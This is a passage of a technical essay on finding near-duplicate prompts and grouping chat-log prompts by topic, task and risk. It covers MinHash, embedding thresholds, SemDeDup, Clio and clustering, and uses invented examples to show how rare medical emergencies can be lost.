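The weakest assumption is that pipelines can recognise copies, which they can do reliably only when the text is identical. Any looser threshold will merge some prompts that need different answers, because a single word can change what a prompt asks for and similarity isn't transitive. These errors aren't spread evenly over the log, and some matter more than others. Wrongly merging image descriptions does almost no harm, but wrongly merging questions about drug doses could remove the only example of a warning.

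The argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that a developer can usually train on one copy of an identical prompt in an identical context if they keep a record of how many times the prompt occurred, how many people sent it, what came before it and what those people did next. With that record, the developer can later restore a popular question's weight or recover the requests inside a jailbreak script, which they couldn't do from the deduplicated texts alone.

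## Methods for finding near-duplicates

Comparing every prompt with every other becomes impractical as the log grows. The invented log of 100,000 prompts contains about 5 billion pairs, and a log of ten million would contain about 50 trillion. Most methods therefore start with a quick calculation on each prompt separately, then compare only the prompts whose results match. The methods that need the least computation find only identical text, while those that need the most can match prompts that have no words in common.

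### Identical text and repeated phrases

Before looking for identical prompts, developers usually normalise the text by removing differences they consider trivial. For *RMGAP*, a test of reward models, Zhou and Li (2026) converted prompts to lower case, stripped whitespace and deleted every character that wasn't a letter or a digit. Exact matching on the normalised text then removed 712 of their 4,275 prompts.

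A hash function makes exact matching fast in a large log. It turns a text of any length into a short number, which is the same for identical texts and almost always different for different ones. A program can then find copies in one pass by checking whether each number has appeared before. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used hashes in *CuraWeb* to cut a collection of 184.9 billion web documents to 41.4 billion before they looked for inexact duplicates.

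Normalising can also erase real differences. Deleting symbols makes "What is 7 + 2?" and "What is 7 − 2?" identical, and turns questions about C++ into questions about C. If the rule keeps only unaccented Latin letters, every prompt in Chinese becomes an empty string, so they all count as copies. Zhou and Li had already discarded non-English prompts, so they didn't face this problem.

Counting n-grams, or sequences of n words, finds prompts that share a phrase but differ elsewhere. Naous and colleagues counted seven-word sequences in WildChat. This works well for large templates, because seven consecutive fixed words are enough to reveal one, however much the rest varies. They later used the same count to check their work and found only 4.19% overlap between the seven-word sequences in their training and test prompts. But a prompt of fewer than seven words has no seven-word sequence to count,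 so the method would miss all the short greetings in the invented log. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so a developer must split the text into words first or count characters instead.

Long repeated passages need a different technique, because nobody knows in advance where they start. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) joined a whole collection into one string and sorted all its endings alphabetically (the text from the first position onward, from the second onward, and so on). Endings that begin with the same passage are then next to each other, so a single scan finds the repeats. They removed repeats of at least 50 tokens. In one collection of news sentences, 90% of the texts were shorter than that, so the method couldn't match them even if they were identical. The same limit applies to many chat prompts,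 which are just as short.

### Jaccard overlap and MinHash

To find prompts that are worded almost alike, developers need a measure of how much two texts overlap. The usual one is the Jaccard overlap. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of n-grams in two prompts, it is the number they share divided by the number that occur in either:

$$s=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} .$$

The overlap depends heavily on n. "How do I change my car tyre?" and "How do I change my car insurance?" have an overlap of 0.75 when compared by single words, 0.71 by pairs of words, 0.5 by five-word sequences and 0 by seven-word sequences. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing n.

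MinHash estimates this overlap without comparing the full sets. It uses a hash function that assigns each n-gram a random number, and for each prompt it keeps only the smallest number among the prompt's n-grams. The chance that two prompts keep the same number equals $s$, for the following reason:

1. Consider all the n-grams that occur in either prompt, $A\cup B$. Since the numbers are random, each of these n-grams is equally likely to have the smallest.
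2. If the n-gram with the smallest number occurs in both prompts, both keep that number.
3. If it occurs in only one prompt, that prompt keeps it and the other keeps a larger number.
4. The kept numbers therefore agree exactly when the smallest belongs to an n-gram in $A\cap B$, which has probability $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|=s$.

(This ignores the tiny chance that two different n-grams get the same number.) Comparing one number per prompt shows only whether the two numbers match, so a program repeats the process with $k$ independent hash functions and stores the $k$ results as the prompt's signature. The fraction of positions at which two signatures agree estimates $s$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/k}$, which is 0.05 for an overlap of 0.5 and 100 hash functions.

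### Locality-sensitive hashing

Signatures are quicker to compare than texts, but there are still 5 billion pairs. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids comparing them all. It divides each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ values and compares two prompts only if their signatures match on every value in at least one band. A program can find those pairs by hashing each band, just as it finds identical prompts.

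All $r$ rows of a given band agree with probability $s^r$, since each agrees independently with probability $s$. The band therefore fails to match with probability $1-s^r$, and all $b$ bands fail with probability $(1-s^r)^b$. The chance that at least one matches is

$$P(\text{flagged})=1-(1-s^r)^b .$$

More rows make each band harder to match, and more bands give a pair more chances. Together they produce a curve that stays low for small overlaps and then climbs steeply, in the region of $s=(1/b)^{1/r}$. The table compares 20 bands of 5 rows with the much larger signature that Lee and colleagues used, which had 450 bands of 20 rows. (They write the formula with the letters $b$ and $r$ the other way round.)

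| Jaccard overlap | Flagged with 20 bands of 5 | Flagged with 450 bands of 20 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | under 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | under 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | over 0.999 | 0.995 |

The smaller signature flags nearly half of all pairs with an overlap of 0.5, so it makes sense only if a second test follows. Running the second test is feasible because most pairs in a log overlap very little. If every pair in the invented log had an overlap of 0.05, 20 bands of 5 rows would flag about 31,000 of the 5 billion. Lee and colleagues also ran a second test, which counted the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. They kept a match only if that number was less than a fifth of the longer text's length. They then joined each chain of matches into one group, and the largest group in a collection of web pages had 250,933 members.

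*SEDD* (2025) still describes MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing as a standard approach to finding approximate duplicates. This method suits web pages better than chat prompts. A seven-word prompt contains only three five-word sequences, so if all three are different, its overlap with another seven-word prompt can only be 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. Changing the last word lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.5, and changing the middle word lowers it to 0. With a threshold of 0.8, the method would match such prompts only if they were identical, and a plain hash could find identical prompts with much less computation.

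### Templates and their slots

Researchers have made opposite complaints about how MinHash handles templates. For *Fine-T2I*, a dataset for training image generators, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose not to use MinHash because it can remove prompts that share a template but differ in meaning. In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) found that their web text still contained dense groups of templated documents after MinHash, such as Nike shoe advertisements with minor changes. Li and colleagues likewise found templated pages that MinHash had missed, including tax calculators for different places. Some of these groups contained hundreds of thousands of documents.

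Both complaints can be right, because the overlap between two uses of a template depends on how many slots it has and where they are. Suppose a 40-word template has one single-word slot near the middle. Each use contains 36 five-word sequences, and changing the slot affects five of them, so two uses share 31 of 41 distinct sequences, an overlap of 0.76. With 20 bands of 5 rows, the chance of flagging them is 99.7%. If the template instead has three such slots, spread well apart, two uses share 21 of 51 distinct sequences, an overlap of 0.41, and the chance of flagging them falls to 21%.

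The number of slots does not show whether their contents matter. MinHash could easily merge two long medical questions that differ only in the name of a drug, yet keep thousands of advertisements that differ in a shoe's name, colour and price. Neither raising nor lowering the threshold would correct both errors.

Masking the slots deals with templates more directly. A developer can find a template's fixed text by counting frequent n-grams, then treat whatever varies between the fixed parts as a slot. It also makes sense to mask things that often vary, such as dates, web addresses and numbers. The program replaces each slot's contents with a placeholder and hashes the result, so all 30,000 uses of the image template in the invented log would get the same hash. This works equally well for any number of slots, provided the fixed text is identical in every use.

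Masking is risky because it hides differences between prompts. "I took 2 tablets" and "I took 20 tablets" become identical once a program masks the numbers. I therefore think masking is a good way to group prompts but a bad basis for deleting them. If developers store the template and the slot contents separately, they can remove image requests with the same subject and style, keep the others, and decide later how much weight to give the whole template.

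### SemDeDup

Embeddings can match paraphrases that share no n-grams at all. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, introduced a method that later pipelines have adopted widely enough to make it worth describing in full:

1. **Embed.** A trained model computes an embedding for every item.
2. **Cluster.** An algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters, each gathered around its average point, or centroid.
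3. **Compare within clusters.** The program computes the cosine similarity of every pair in the same cluster and treats pairs above a threshold as duplicates.
4. **Keep one.** From each group of duplicates, it keeps the item least similar to the centroid and removes the rest.

This method uses clusters to save computation, whereas the next section treats them as topics. Splitting the invented log evenly into 100 clusters would reduce the number of comparisons from 5 billion to about 50 million. However, the program would never compare duplicates that fall in different clusters. Abbas and colleagues estimated this loss on 440 million images divided into 50,000 clusters. They estimated that the method found 94.6% of duplicates at a threshold that kept 63% of the images, and 89.0% at a looser threshold that kept 40%. Ma and colleagues, who used embeddings but divided their prompts into only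 128 groups, added a second pass to find duplicates across groups. The two passes together reduced 44.8 million prompts to 5.56 million.

In step 4, the pseudocode for SemDeDup compares each item with every earlier item in its cluster, including those already marked for removal. If it processes a chain like the earlier tyre and insurance prompts in the order A, B, C, it removes B because it is similar to A, then removes C because it is similar to B, even though nothing similar to C remains. Comparing each prompt only with those already kept avoids this.

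Abbas and colleagues removed half the images from their collection and lost almost no accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test (68.27%, against 68.74% with the full collection). The gains on web text were more modest, and the text embeddings they used are now a weak point. These embeddings came from a general language model with 125 million parameters. In the instructions for its own implementation, NVIDIA advises against using such models and recommends ones trained to embed sentences.

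### Which copy survives

In image experiments by Abbas and colleagues, the choice of which copy to keep hardly affected accuracy. They trained models on 40% of the collection and measured accuracy on ImageNet, which was 66.90% when they kept the items least similar to the centroid, 66.73% when they kept the most similar, and 66.90% when they kept random ones. But ImageNet accuracy is an average across common objects, so it couldn't reveal the loss of one important item from a large group.

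Suppose that a group contains 39 wordings of "How many paracetamol tablets can I take in a day?" and one message that adds "I've already had twelve". The addition probably moves that prompt away from the centroid, and the choice of rule then decides whether it survives:

| Rule for the survivor | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Least similar to the centroid | The possible overdose survives, and the routine question disappears |
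| Most similar to the centroid | The routine question survives, and the possible overdose disappears |
| Random | The possible overdose has a 1 in 40 chance |
| Longest text | The possible overdose probably survives |
| Earliest in the log | The result depends on who wrote first |

NVIDIA's deduplication component *SemanticClusterLevelDedup* can favour either outliers ("hard", the default) or typical items ("easy"). The "hard" rule seems preferable for a log with rare, serious messages, but it also favours garbled text and odd jokes, since these lie far from the centroid too. If only the unusual prompt survives from a group of near-duplicates, a model may learn to treat an ordinary question about paracetamol as an emergency.

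Other rules choose which copy to keep by its quality. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) applied SemDeDup to video and kept the copy with the highest resolution. For prompts, a developer could keep the one with the most context, or the one whose user went on to explain what was wrong with the answer. Lee and colleagues instead kept the test copy when copies appeared in both training and test data, so that a model couldn't score well by having seen the answers.

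None of these rules makes it safe to merge the 40 paracetamol prompts. Keeping two or three dissimilar prompts from each group leaves a little repetition but loses less than looking for one perfect representative.

### Negation and other small edits

Ma and colleagues replaced MinHash with embeddings to avoid merging prompts that share wording but differ in meaning. Recent tests suggest that embedding-based methods often merge such prompts too.

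Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested current embedding models on pairs of English sentences that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence in each pair, for example turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Among pairs that people considered almost equivalent, the first sentence was closer to its paraphrase than to its negation only 77% of the time. Among pairs that people considered roughly similar, the negation was closer in 52% of cases. One model gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.82 to a good paraphrase and 0.94 to its negation.

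In a longer text, one small word affects the similarity score even less. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two long sentences about grants that differed only in the words "very well" and had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that embedding models learn what a word means from the words around it, and statements and their negations occur in much the same surroundings. But *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in models that embed image captions, adding "not" does move an embedding in a fairly consistent direction, by about 31% of its length. If both embeddings have the same length, their cosine similarity is still about 0.95, so the two texts would count as duplicates under nearly any threshold.

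If an embedding contains information about negation but gives it little weight, a developer might be able to recover it. Cao's method gives more weight to the dimensions that best separate negations from paraphrases, and it improved the results without retraining the models. Cao recommends it only for tasks that depend on negation, because ordinary topic matching needs the original weights. *Similarity Is Not Logic* also found a weaker signal for "no" and "without" than for "not". Prompts often use these words, as in a request for a cake recipe without nuts.

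A language model could instead read each candidate pair and judge whether one answer would serve for both prompts. This would take a lot of compute for 5 billion pairs but is practical for the few that an embedding has flagged. Embeddings are also better suited to finding possible duplicates than to making the final judgment.

Many pipelines embed only the beginning of a long prompt. NVIDIA's example settings stop after 512 tokens. A 500-word jailbreak script will usually fill that space, so two prompts that share the script but end with different requests get the same embedding. Splitting long prompts into parts and comparing the parts would avoid this.

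All of these tests used English text. Other languages express negation differently, sometimes with a change inside a word, so the error rates may not apply to the non-English prompts in a multilingual log.

### Setting a threshold

Arena sets its threshold for duplicates at a cosine similarity of 0.7, measured with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Its researchers chose this threshold by reading pairs of prompts and judging at what similarity they were asking for the same thing. Zhou and Li also use 0.70, but with Google's EmbeddingGemma-300M. After exact matching, this step removed another 192 of their 3,563 prompts. They also use 0.70 as the minimum similarity for accepting a generated paraphrase.

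The two thresholds look the same but could differ greatly in strictness, because each embedding model's similarity scores fall in a different range. Cao found that most models gave scores between 0.2 and 0.8 to sentence pairs that people considered very dissimilar, while the E5 family gave such pairs scores between 0.6 and 1. A threshold of 0.7 on an E5 model would merge many sentences that have almost nothing in common.

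Two models can rank pairs by similarity in exactly the same order and still need different thresholds. Suppose the second model's score is 0.6 plus 0.4 times the first model's. A threshold of 0.7 on the first model then corresponds to 0.88 on the second. Using 0.7 on the second model would instead accept pairs that the first scores as low as 0.25.

The right threshold also depends on the kind of text, as it did for semantic caches. Li and colleagues also chose EmbeddingGemma-300M, after comparing four models on web documents, and had GPT-4o judge pairs at different levels of similarity. Between 0.90 and 0.92, 85% of the pairs were not real duplicates, and between 0.99 and 1.00, 37.5% still were not. Zhou and Li's threshold of 0.70 would be far too loose by that standard, but they applied it to short prompts from curated tests, where it removed only about 5%, and they may have defined duplicates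 differently. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular small model, Ma and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8, while NVIDIA's example uses 0.99.

Some developers, such as Abbas and colleagues, adjust their threshold until the collection reaches the size they want, rather than looking for the point at which prompts stop being duplicates. This is reasonable for meeting a training budget, but the resulting threshold isn't evidence about which items are the same.

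A sounder method is to label pairs by hand and calculate two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that really are duplicates, and recall is the share of real duplicates that the threshold flags. A random sample of pairs would contain hardly any duplicates, so it is better to sample from several ranges of similarity and ask people whether one answer would serve for both prompts. Suppose a developer did this for the invented log, after dealing with exact copies and templates, and labelled 200 pairs in each range. The figures are invented:

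| Similarity | Pairs in the log | Labelled as duplicates | Estimated duplicates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 40,000 | 96% | 38,400 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 30,000 | 80% | 24,000 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 100,000 | 30% | 30,000 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 380,000 | 2% | 7,600 |

A threshold of 0.90 would flag 70,000 pairs, of which 62,400 are duplicates, so its precision is 89%. The table contains an estimated 100,000 duplicates, so recall at this threshold is 62%. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 raises recall to 92% but cuts precision to 54%, and at 0.70 precision is 18%. The developer has to weight each range by its number of pairs, because pooling the 800 labels without weighting would give a precision of 52% at 0.70, almost three times the real figure.

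The estimates for the lowest range are uncertain because they rest on only four pairs (2% of 200). The true number of duplicates there could plausibly be from about 2,000 to 19,000. The calculation also omits duplicates with a similarity below 0.70, so all the recall figures are somewhat too high.

Li and colleagues reduced errors by requiring more than one match before removing a document. Each match adds points according to its similarity, from 2 for 0.90 to 8 for 0.99 and above, and the program removes a document only when its total exceeds 10. The share of mistakes fell from 37.5% to 28.03% in the highest similarity range and from 85.0% to 44.37% in the lowest. Since one match adds at most 8 points, a document with only one duplicate always stays. The method therefore leaves most small groups intact and mainly removes documents from large ones, which suits a log in which a few templates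 cause most of the repetition.

Precision matters more for questions about medicines than for greetings, but overall precision can hide errors in the medical questions. If 100 of the 70,000 pairs flagged at 0.90 concerned medicines, getting all 100 wrong would lower overall precision by less than 0.15 percentage points. A random sample of 200 flagged pairs would probably contain none of them, so the developer has to find and label those pairs separately.

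## Grouping prompts by topic, task and risk

Unlike deduplication, grouping keeps every prompt and assigns each one to a group that a developer can count and give a quota. It also needs a looser kind of similarity. "How do I bleed a radiator?" and "Why does my boiler keep losing pressure?" need separate answers, so they aren't duplicates, but both belong in a group about home heating. Developers can let an algorithm find clusters among the prompts' embeddings, or define the groups in advance and have people or a language model label each prompt.

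### Three clustering algorithms

**K-means**, the algorithm that SemDeDup uses to limit its comparisons, starts from k provisional centres, where k is the number of clusters that the developer wants. It assigns each prompt to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between prompts and their centres,

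$$J=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2 ,$$

where $x$ is a prompt's embedding and $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $C_j$. The algorithm can stop at an arrangement that is not the best one, so the result depends partly on the random starting centres.

This objective gives small groups little influence. Merging clusters of $m$ and $n$ prompts whose centres are a distance $d$ apart raises $J$ by

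$$\frac{mn}{m+n}\,d^2 .$$

Suppose the 100 disclosures of suicidal thoughts in the invented log share a cluster with 4,900 messages about sleep and stress, and the centres of the two groups are a distance $d$ apart. Giving the disclosures their own cluster would lower $J$ by $98d^2$. Splitting the 30,000 image prompts into equal halves with centres a distance $e$ apart would lower it by $7{,}500e^2$. If only one more cluster is available, splitting the image prompts lowers $J$ more unless $d$ is almost nine times $e$. If deduplication first cuts the image prompts to 3,000, that threshold falls to about 2.8 times $e$.

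K-means also has no place for prompts that fit nowhere. It assigns each one to the nearest centre, however far away that is.

There is no agreed way to choose k. One common guide is the silhouette score, which compares a prompt's average distance $a$ to the rest of its own cluster with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)} .$$

A silhouette score near 1 means that a prompt clearly belongs in its cluster, and a score near 0 means that it lies on the border between clusters. *JE-IRT* (2025) ran k-means on exam questions with k, the number of clusters, between 37 and 87. The silhouette scores were low throughout, which suggests that the questions don't form sharply separate clusters. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) used 12 or 15 clusters for each task and explicitly does not treat these as the true number of categories.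 It makes more sense to treat k as a choice of how finely to divide the prompts.

The way the number of clusters, k, is chosen can still hide small groups. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), which clusters text from models talking to each other, excluded clusterings with very small clusters before choosing k. That may be reasonable for studying broad patterns, but applying the same rule to a chat log could exclude the only clustering that separated the disclosures.

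**Hierarchical clustering** usually starts with each prompt in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, which produces a tree. "Closest" can be defined in several ways. Ward's method, for example, merges the pair whose merger raises $J$ least. The developer cuts the tree at some level to get groups, and can later cut it elsewhere for coarser or finer groups without reclustering. An unusual prompt may stay unmerged until the last few steps, in which case a fine cut leaves it as a cluster of one. The standard algorithm needs the distance between every pair of prompts, so for a large log it makes sense to run k-means first and build the tree from its clusters.

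**HDBSCAN**, a density-based method, finds regions where prompts are close together. It measures density by the distance from each prompt to, say, its tenth-nearest neighbour. It then builds a tree of the groups that appear as the required density changes, and keeps those that persist over the widest range of densities. The developer sets a minimum cluster size instead of the number of clusters, and the algorithm labels prompts outside the dense regions as noise.

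*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) clustered messages from a chat platform with HDBSCAN, requiring at least 25 messages per cluster. A language model then merged the resulting topics into 44 intents, which the researchers reviewed by hand. With that minimum, the 100 disclosures could form a cluster if their embeddings were close enough. But people express suicidal thoughts in very different ways, so many disclosures might end up in the noise with typing errors and idle remarks. Keeping the noise as a separate group at least allows someone to search it for them later, whereas moving each prompt to the nearest cluster would hide them among other prompts.

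### Tags from a language model

The embedding of a raw prompt reflects its wording and language as well as its purpose. A language model can instead read the prompt and state its purpose. In an early example, *#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) asked ChatGPT to give every query in a collection of training sets as many short intention tags as applied, without a list to choose from. A prompt can therefore belong to several groups, and the groups' shares can add up to more than 100%.

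ChatGPT produced over 100,000 distinct tags, many of them variants such as "request for information" and "information request". Lu and colleagues dropped tags that occurred fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541. Standardising spelling and word endings reduced these to 7,157, and merging tags with similar embeddings left 6,587. They then combined tags that nearly always occurred together.

Dropping rare tags before merging variants can erase an uncommon intention. If ChatGPT had used ten different tags for the 100 disclosures in the invented log, each ten times, the filter would have removed all ten tags before the merging step could combine their counts.

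GPT-4 checked the tags in 4,000 cases. It judged all of a query's tags correct in 96.1% of the precision cases, and found that a tag kept the same meaning across queries in 86.6% of the consistency cases. Three people reviewed only 40 cases, and their majority vote approved all of them. A human check this small would be weak evidence for any model's labels, including those from the much better models released since 2023.

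### Clio and its successors

Anthropic's Clio combines a language model with k-means. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user is asking for, in at most two sentences and without identifying details.
2. An embedding model turns these summaries into embeddings, and k-means clusters them.
3. A second model names each cluster after reading 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside.
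4. The second model arranges the clusters into broader categories.

Summarising conversations before clustering them helps group those that ask for the same thing in different formats. For example, Clio found a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on one topic, which was coordinated abuse. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's steps separately and together. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and the main fault was that summaries of long conversations sometimes omitted a request. They also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that on average about 3% of a cluster's conversations didn't clearly belong there. To test the steps together, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages from 20 known categories. Clio put 94% of them in the right category,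 compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of harmful or inappropriate requests, it got 84% right.

These are good results for large groups. The 20 artificial categories averaged nearly a thousand conversations each, or 5% of the data, while the disclosures make up 0.1% of the invented log. The test also had Clio match its clusters to a given list of the broad categories, so it didn't show that Clio would discover them unaided. In a separate unaided test, Clio put many geopolitics questions in a cluster that also covered technology troubleshooting.

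Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, to protect privacy. Tamkin and colleagues don't publish either minimum, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on such systems, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too small a cluster. Anthropic turns these minimums off when it uses Clio to look for abuse, but Tamkin and colleagues still warn that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

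Clio's privacy protection depends on models following instructions to leave out personal details. Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead offers differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much adding or removing any one conversation can change the probability of each possible output. It adds random noise to each cluster's size and skips the cluster if the noisy size falls below a threshold. A small cluster can therefore appear in one run and disappear in the next by chance.

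Liu and colleagues built a simplified Clio and set k so that clusters averaged about 150 conversations. On the invented log, that rule would give 667 clusters. If they were equal in size, the image template would fill 200 of them and the disclosures less than one. With a minimum cluster size of 50, the disclosures would have their own cluster in the results only if at least half of them were grouped together.

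A developer can leave clusters below a minimum size out of the report that analysts see and still train on their prompts. But if the developer also uses that report to set quotas, the omitted clusters won't get any.

### The axis decides what can be rebalanced

Groups can follow a prompt's topic, its task, its language, the user who sent it, or the risk of a bad answer. These axes divide the log in different ways. The following prompts are invented:

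| Prompt | Topic | Task | Language | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Max daily dose of paracetamol? Pharmacology exam tomorrow" | Medicine | Factual question | English | Low |
| "Took 30 paracetamol an hour ago and feel fine, is that ok?" | Medicine | Factual question | English | Emergency |
| "Traduis cette notice de paracétamol en anglais" | Medicine | Translation | French | Low |
| "Help me write a letter my kids will find after I'm gone tonight" | Family | Writing | English | Possible emergency |

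The first three prompts share a topic, and the first two share a task. Only grouping by risk puts the overdose and the letter together and leaves out the exam question.

Changing a group's weight does not change the proportions inside it. If a developer samples evenly from a group with weight $w$ and $n$ prompts, each prompt gets a weight of $w/n$. Suppose the medicine cluster in the invented log contains 1,000 prompts, of which ten describe an overdose in progress and the rest are mostly revision questions. Raising medicine from 1% to 5% of the prompt set would raise the overdose prompts from 0.01% to 0.05%, but there would still be 99 other medical prompts for each one. To change that ratio, the developer needs a separate stratum for emergencies.

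Other problems require grouping prompts along other axes, such as by user. If a dozen accounts had sent all 30,000 image prompts, a cap on each user would shrink that group immediately, while a quota for English would not target it specifically.

*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing in real training data. The researchers used a language model to label two public training sets by task, difficulty, language, safety and other properties, and fewer than 3% of examples ended up without usable labels. In one set, Tulu, 36% of the examples were mathematics, half were hard, and 95% had only one exchange between user and assistant. Setting quotas by task could reduce the share of mathematics, but it couldn't add long conversations about mathematics, because the set has almost none.

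Clustering also requires choosing an axis, even though nobody writes a list of categories. In Clio, the question used to summarise each conversation determines which conversations end up close together. Asking about the topic would probably put the revision question beside the overdose prompt. Asking what the user needs and how urgently might separate them, although Tamkin and colleagues didn't test this.

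Labelling by risk also produces errors. Tamkin and colleagues asked a model to rate how concerning conversations were from 1 to 5, and its ratings on 200 conversations had a rank correlation of 0.84 with people's ratings. They then compared such ratings with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers often wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed sexually explicit material in translation requests. A developer who filled a high-risk stratum with flagged prompts would therefore include too many harmless prompts and too few sexually explicit translation requests.

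Grouping prompts by every axis at once makes the groups too small. Twenty topics, 12 tasks, 15 languages and three risk levels make 10,800 combinations, which would average only nine prompts each in the invented log. *InfiAlign* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sampling along two axes separately. It takes a balanced sample across subject labels and an even sample across k-means clusters, then merges the two. This keeps the groups large enough to use, but it doesn't guarantee prompts from any particular combination, such as emergencies in French.

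### Choosing prompts near the centre

After forming clusters, a developer still has to choose prompts from each one. Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *R3*, describe a detailed procedure for this. They were training a reward model and needed to reduce more than 4 million examples from public datasets to 20,000. They set a quota for each dataset by hand, then ran k-means within it, or within each labelled subcategory if the dataset had them. They tried every k from 3 to 10 and kept the one with the best silhouette score. (The paper prints the score's two distances in the opposite order, which would select the worst k, presumably by mistake.)

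They took at least 10 samples from each cluster. The first quarter of the picks were the examples nearest the centre. For the rest, they repeatedly chose the example $x$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(x,q_C)-(1-\lambda)\max_{r\in R}\text{sim}(x,r),$$

where sim is cosine similarity, $q_C$ is the cluster's centre, $R$ is the set of examples already chosen, and $\lambda$ was 0.5. The first term rewards closeness to the centre and the second penalises resemblance to an earlier pick.

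The invented scores below illustrate what this favours in a medicine cluster:

| Prompt | Similarity to centre | Similarity to nearest pick | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "What does ibuprofen do?" | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.010 |
| "Can I take ibuprofen while breastfeeding?" | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.075 |
| "took them all and now I can't stop shaking" | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.010 |

The breastfeeding question scores highest because it is clearly about medicines but adds something new. The last message is unlike anything chosen so far, but scores no better than a routine question because it is also far from the centre.

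Picking central prompts favours typical requests in the cluster's most common style and language. This helps avoid garbled text and prompts that k-means has put in the wrong cluster, but it is a poor way to find emergencies, which people often describe in fragments. By default, NVIDIA's deduplication software keeps the copy farthest from the centre, so a pipeline using both methods would first favour unusual prompts and then pass over many of them.

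The minimum of 10 doesn't compensate for this, because it guarantees places for clusters. With at most ten clusters in each run, a group as small as the disclosures is unlikely to have its own. Later filters can also undo the balance. Anugraha and colleagues cut the 20,000 examples to 3,949 by removing those that a model had judged wrongly and those that were too easy for a small model. One source of programming problems grew from 15% of the examples to 28%.

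Cai and colleagues instead favoured long answers within each cluster, treating length as a rough sign of difficulty. This suits mathematics and programming, but the best answer to someone in danger is often short.

### Whether clusters stay the same

A quota for a group of prompts is hard to maintain if the group changes every time someone runs the clustering algorithm. Researchers often measure stability with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how many pairs of items are together in both clusterings or apart in both. The index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 when the agreement is no better than chance.

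*TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard topic-modelling software often reaches an agreement of only about 0.72 between runs with different random seeds. *JE-IRT* found more stability across ten k-means runs with different seeds, but it measured how well each clustering matched known school subjects. Two clusterings can match the subjects equally well and still group individual questions differently.

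A language model can also group the same items differently each time it is run. *AgentGrad* (2026) had a model group the same items by meaning five times and found average agreement of 0.515 on one dataset and 0.412 on another. The items were written feedback on the performance of AI systems, so results might differ for user prompts.

Evidence on changing the embedding model is more encouraging, though less direct. In *RAILS* (2026), embeddings suggest candidate groups and a language model decides where each item goes. Swapping the embedding model changed the average match with known labels by no more than about one point out of 100, while swapping the language model changed it by several. The embedding model may matter more in k-means, which groups items by their embeddings alone. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found that a map of topics in models'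 writing kept its broad pattern under a second embedding model, but this doesn't show that each prompt would stay in the same group.

None of these tests compares clusters from different months of a chat log, which probably differ. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* shows that conversations with long shared openings increased sharply in WildChat after September 2024 and make up 39% of the newer release. If a developer kept the old cluster centres, these conversations would enlarge the nearest clusters. If the developer ran k-means again with the same k, these conversations could take up several centres and force other topics to merge, even if ordinary users were asking the same things as before.

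*Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025) describes a test that developers could adapt. The test clustered short biographies 100 times with different seeds, 100 times with different samples of the texts, and 100 times with a random 80% of the embedding's dimensions. For a chat log, developers should add a comparison between months and report results for small groups separately. The invented image template contains about 450 million pairs of prompts and the disclosures contain 4,950, so the adjusted Rand index would hardly change if every disclosure moved to a different cluster.

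### Fixed taxonomies and discovered clusters

A fixed taxonomy is a list of categories with written definitions. Its main advantage is that a developer can compare this month's counts with last month's, and an auditor can check whether a prompt fits a category's definition. To compare their results with OpenAI's figures, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, applied OpenAI's published list of 24 topics to 202,590 conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

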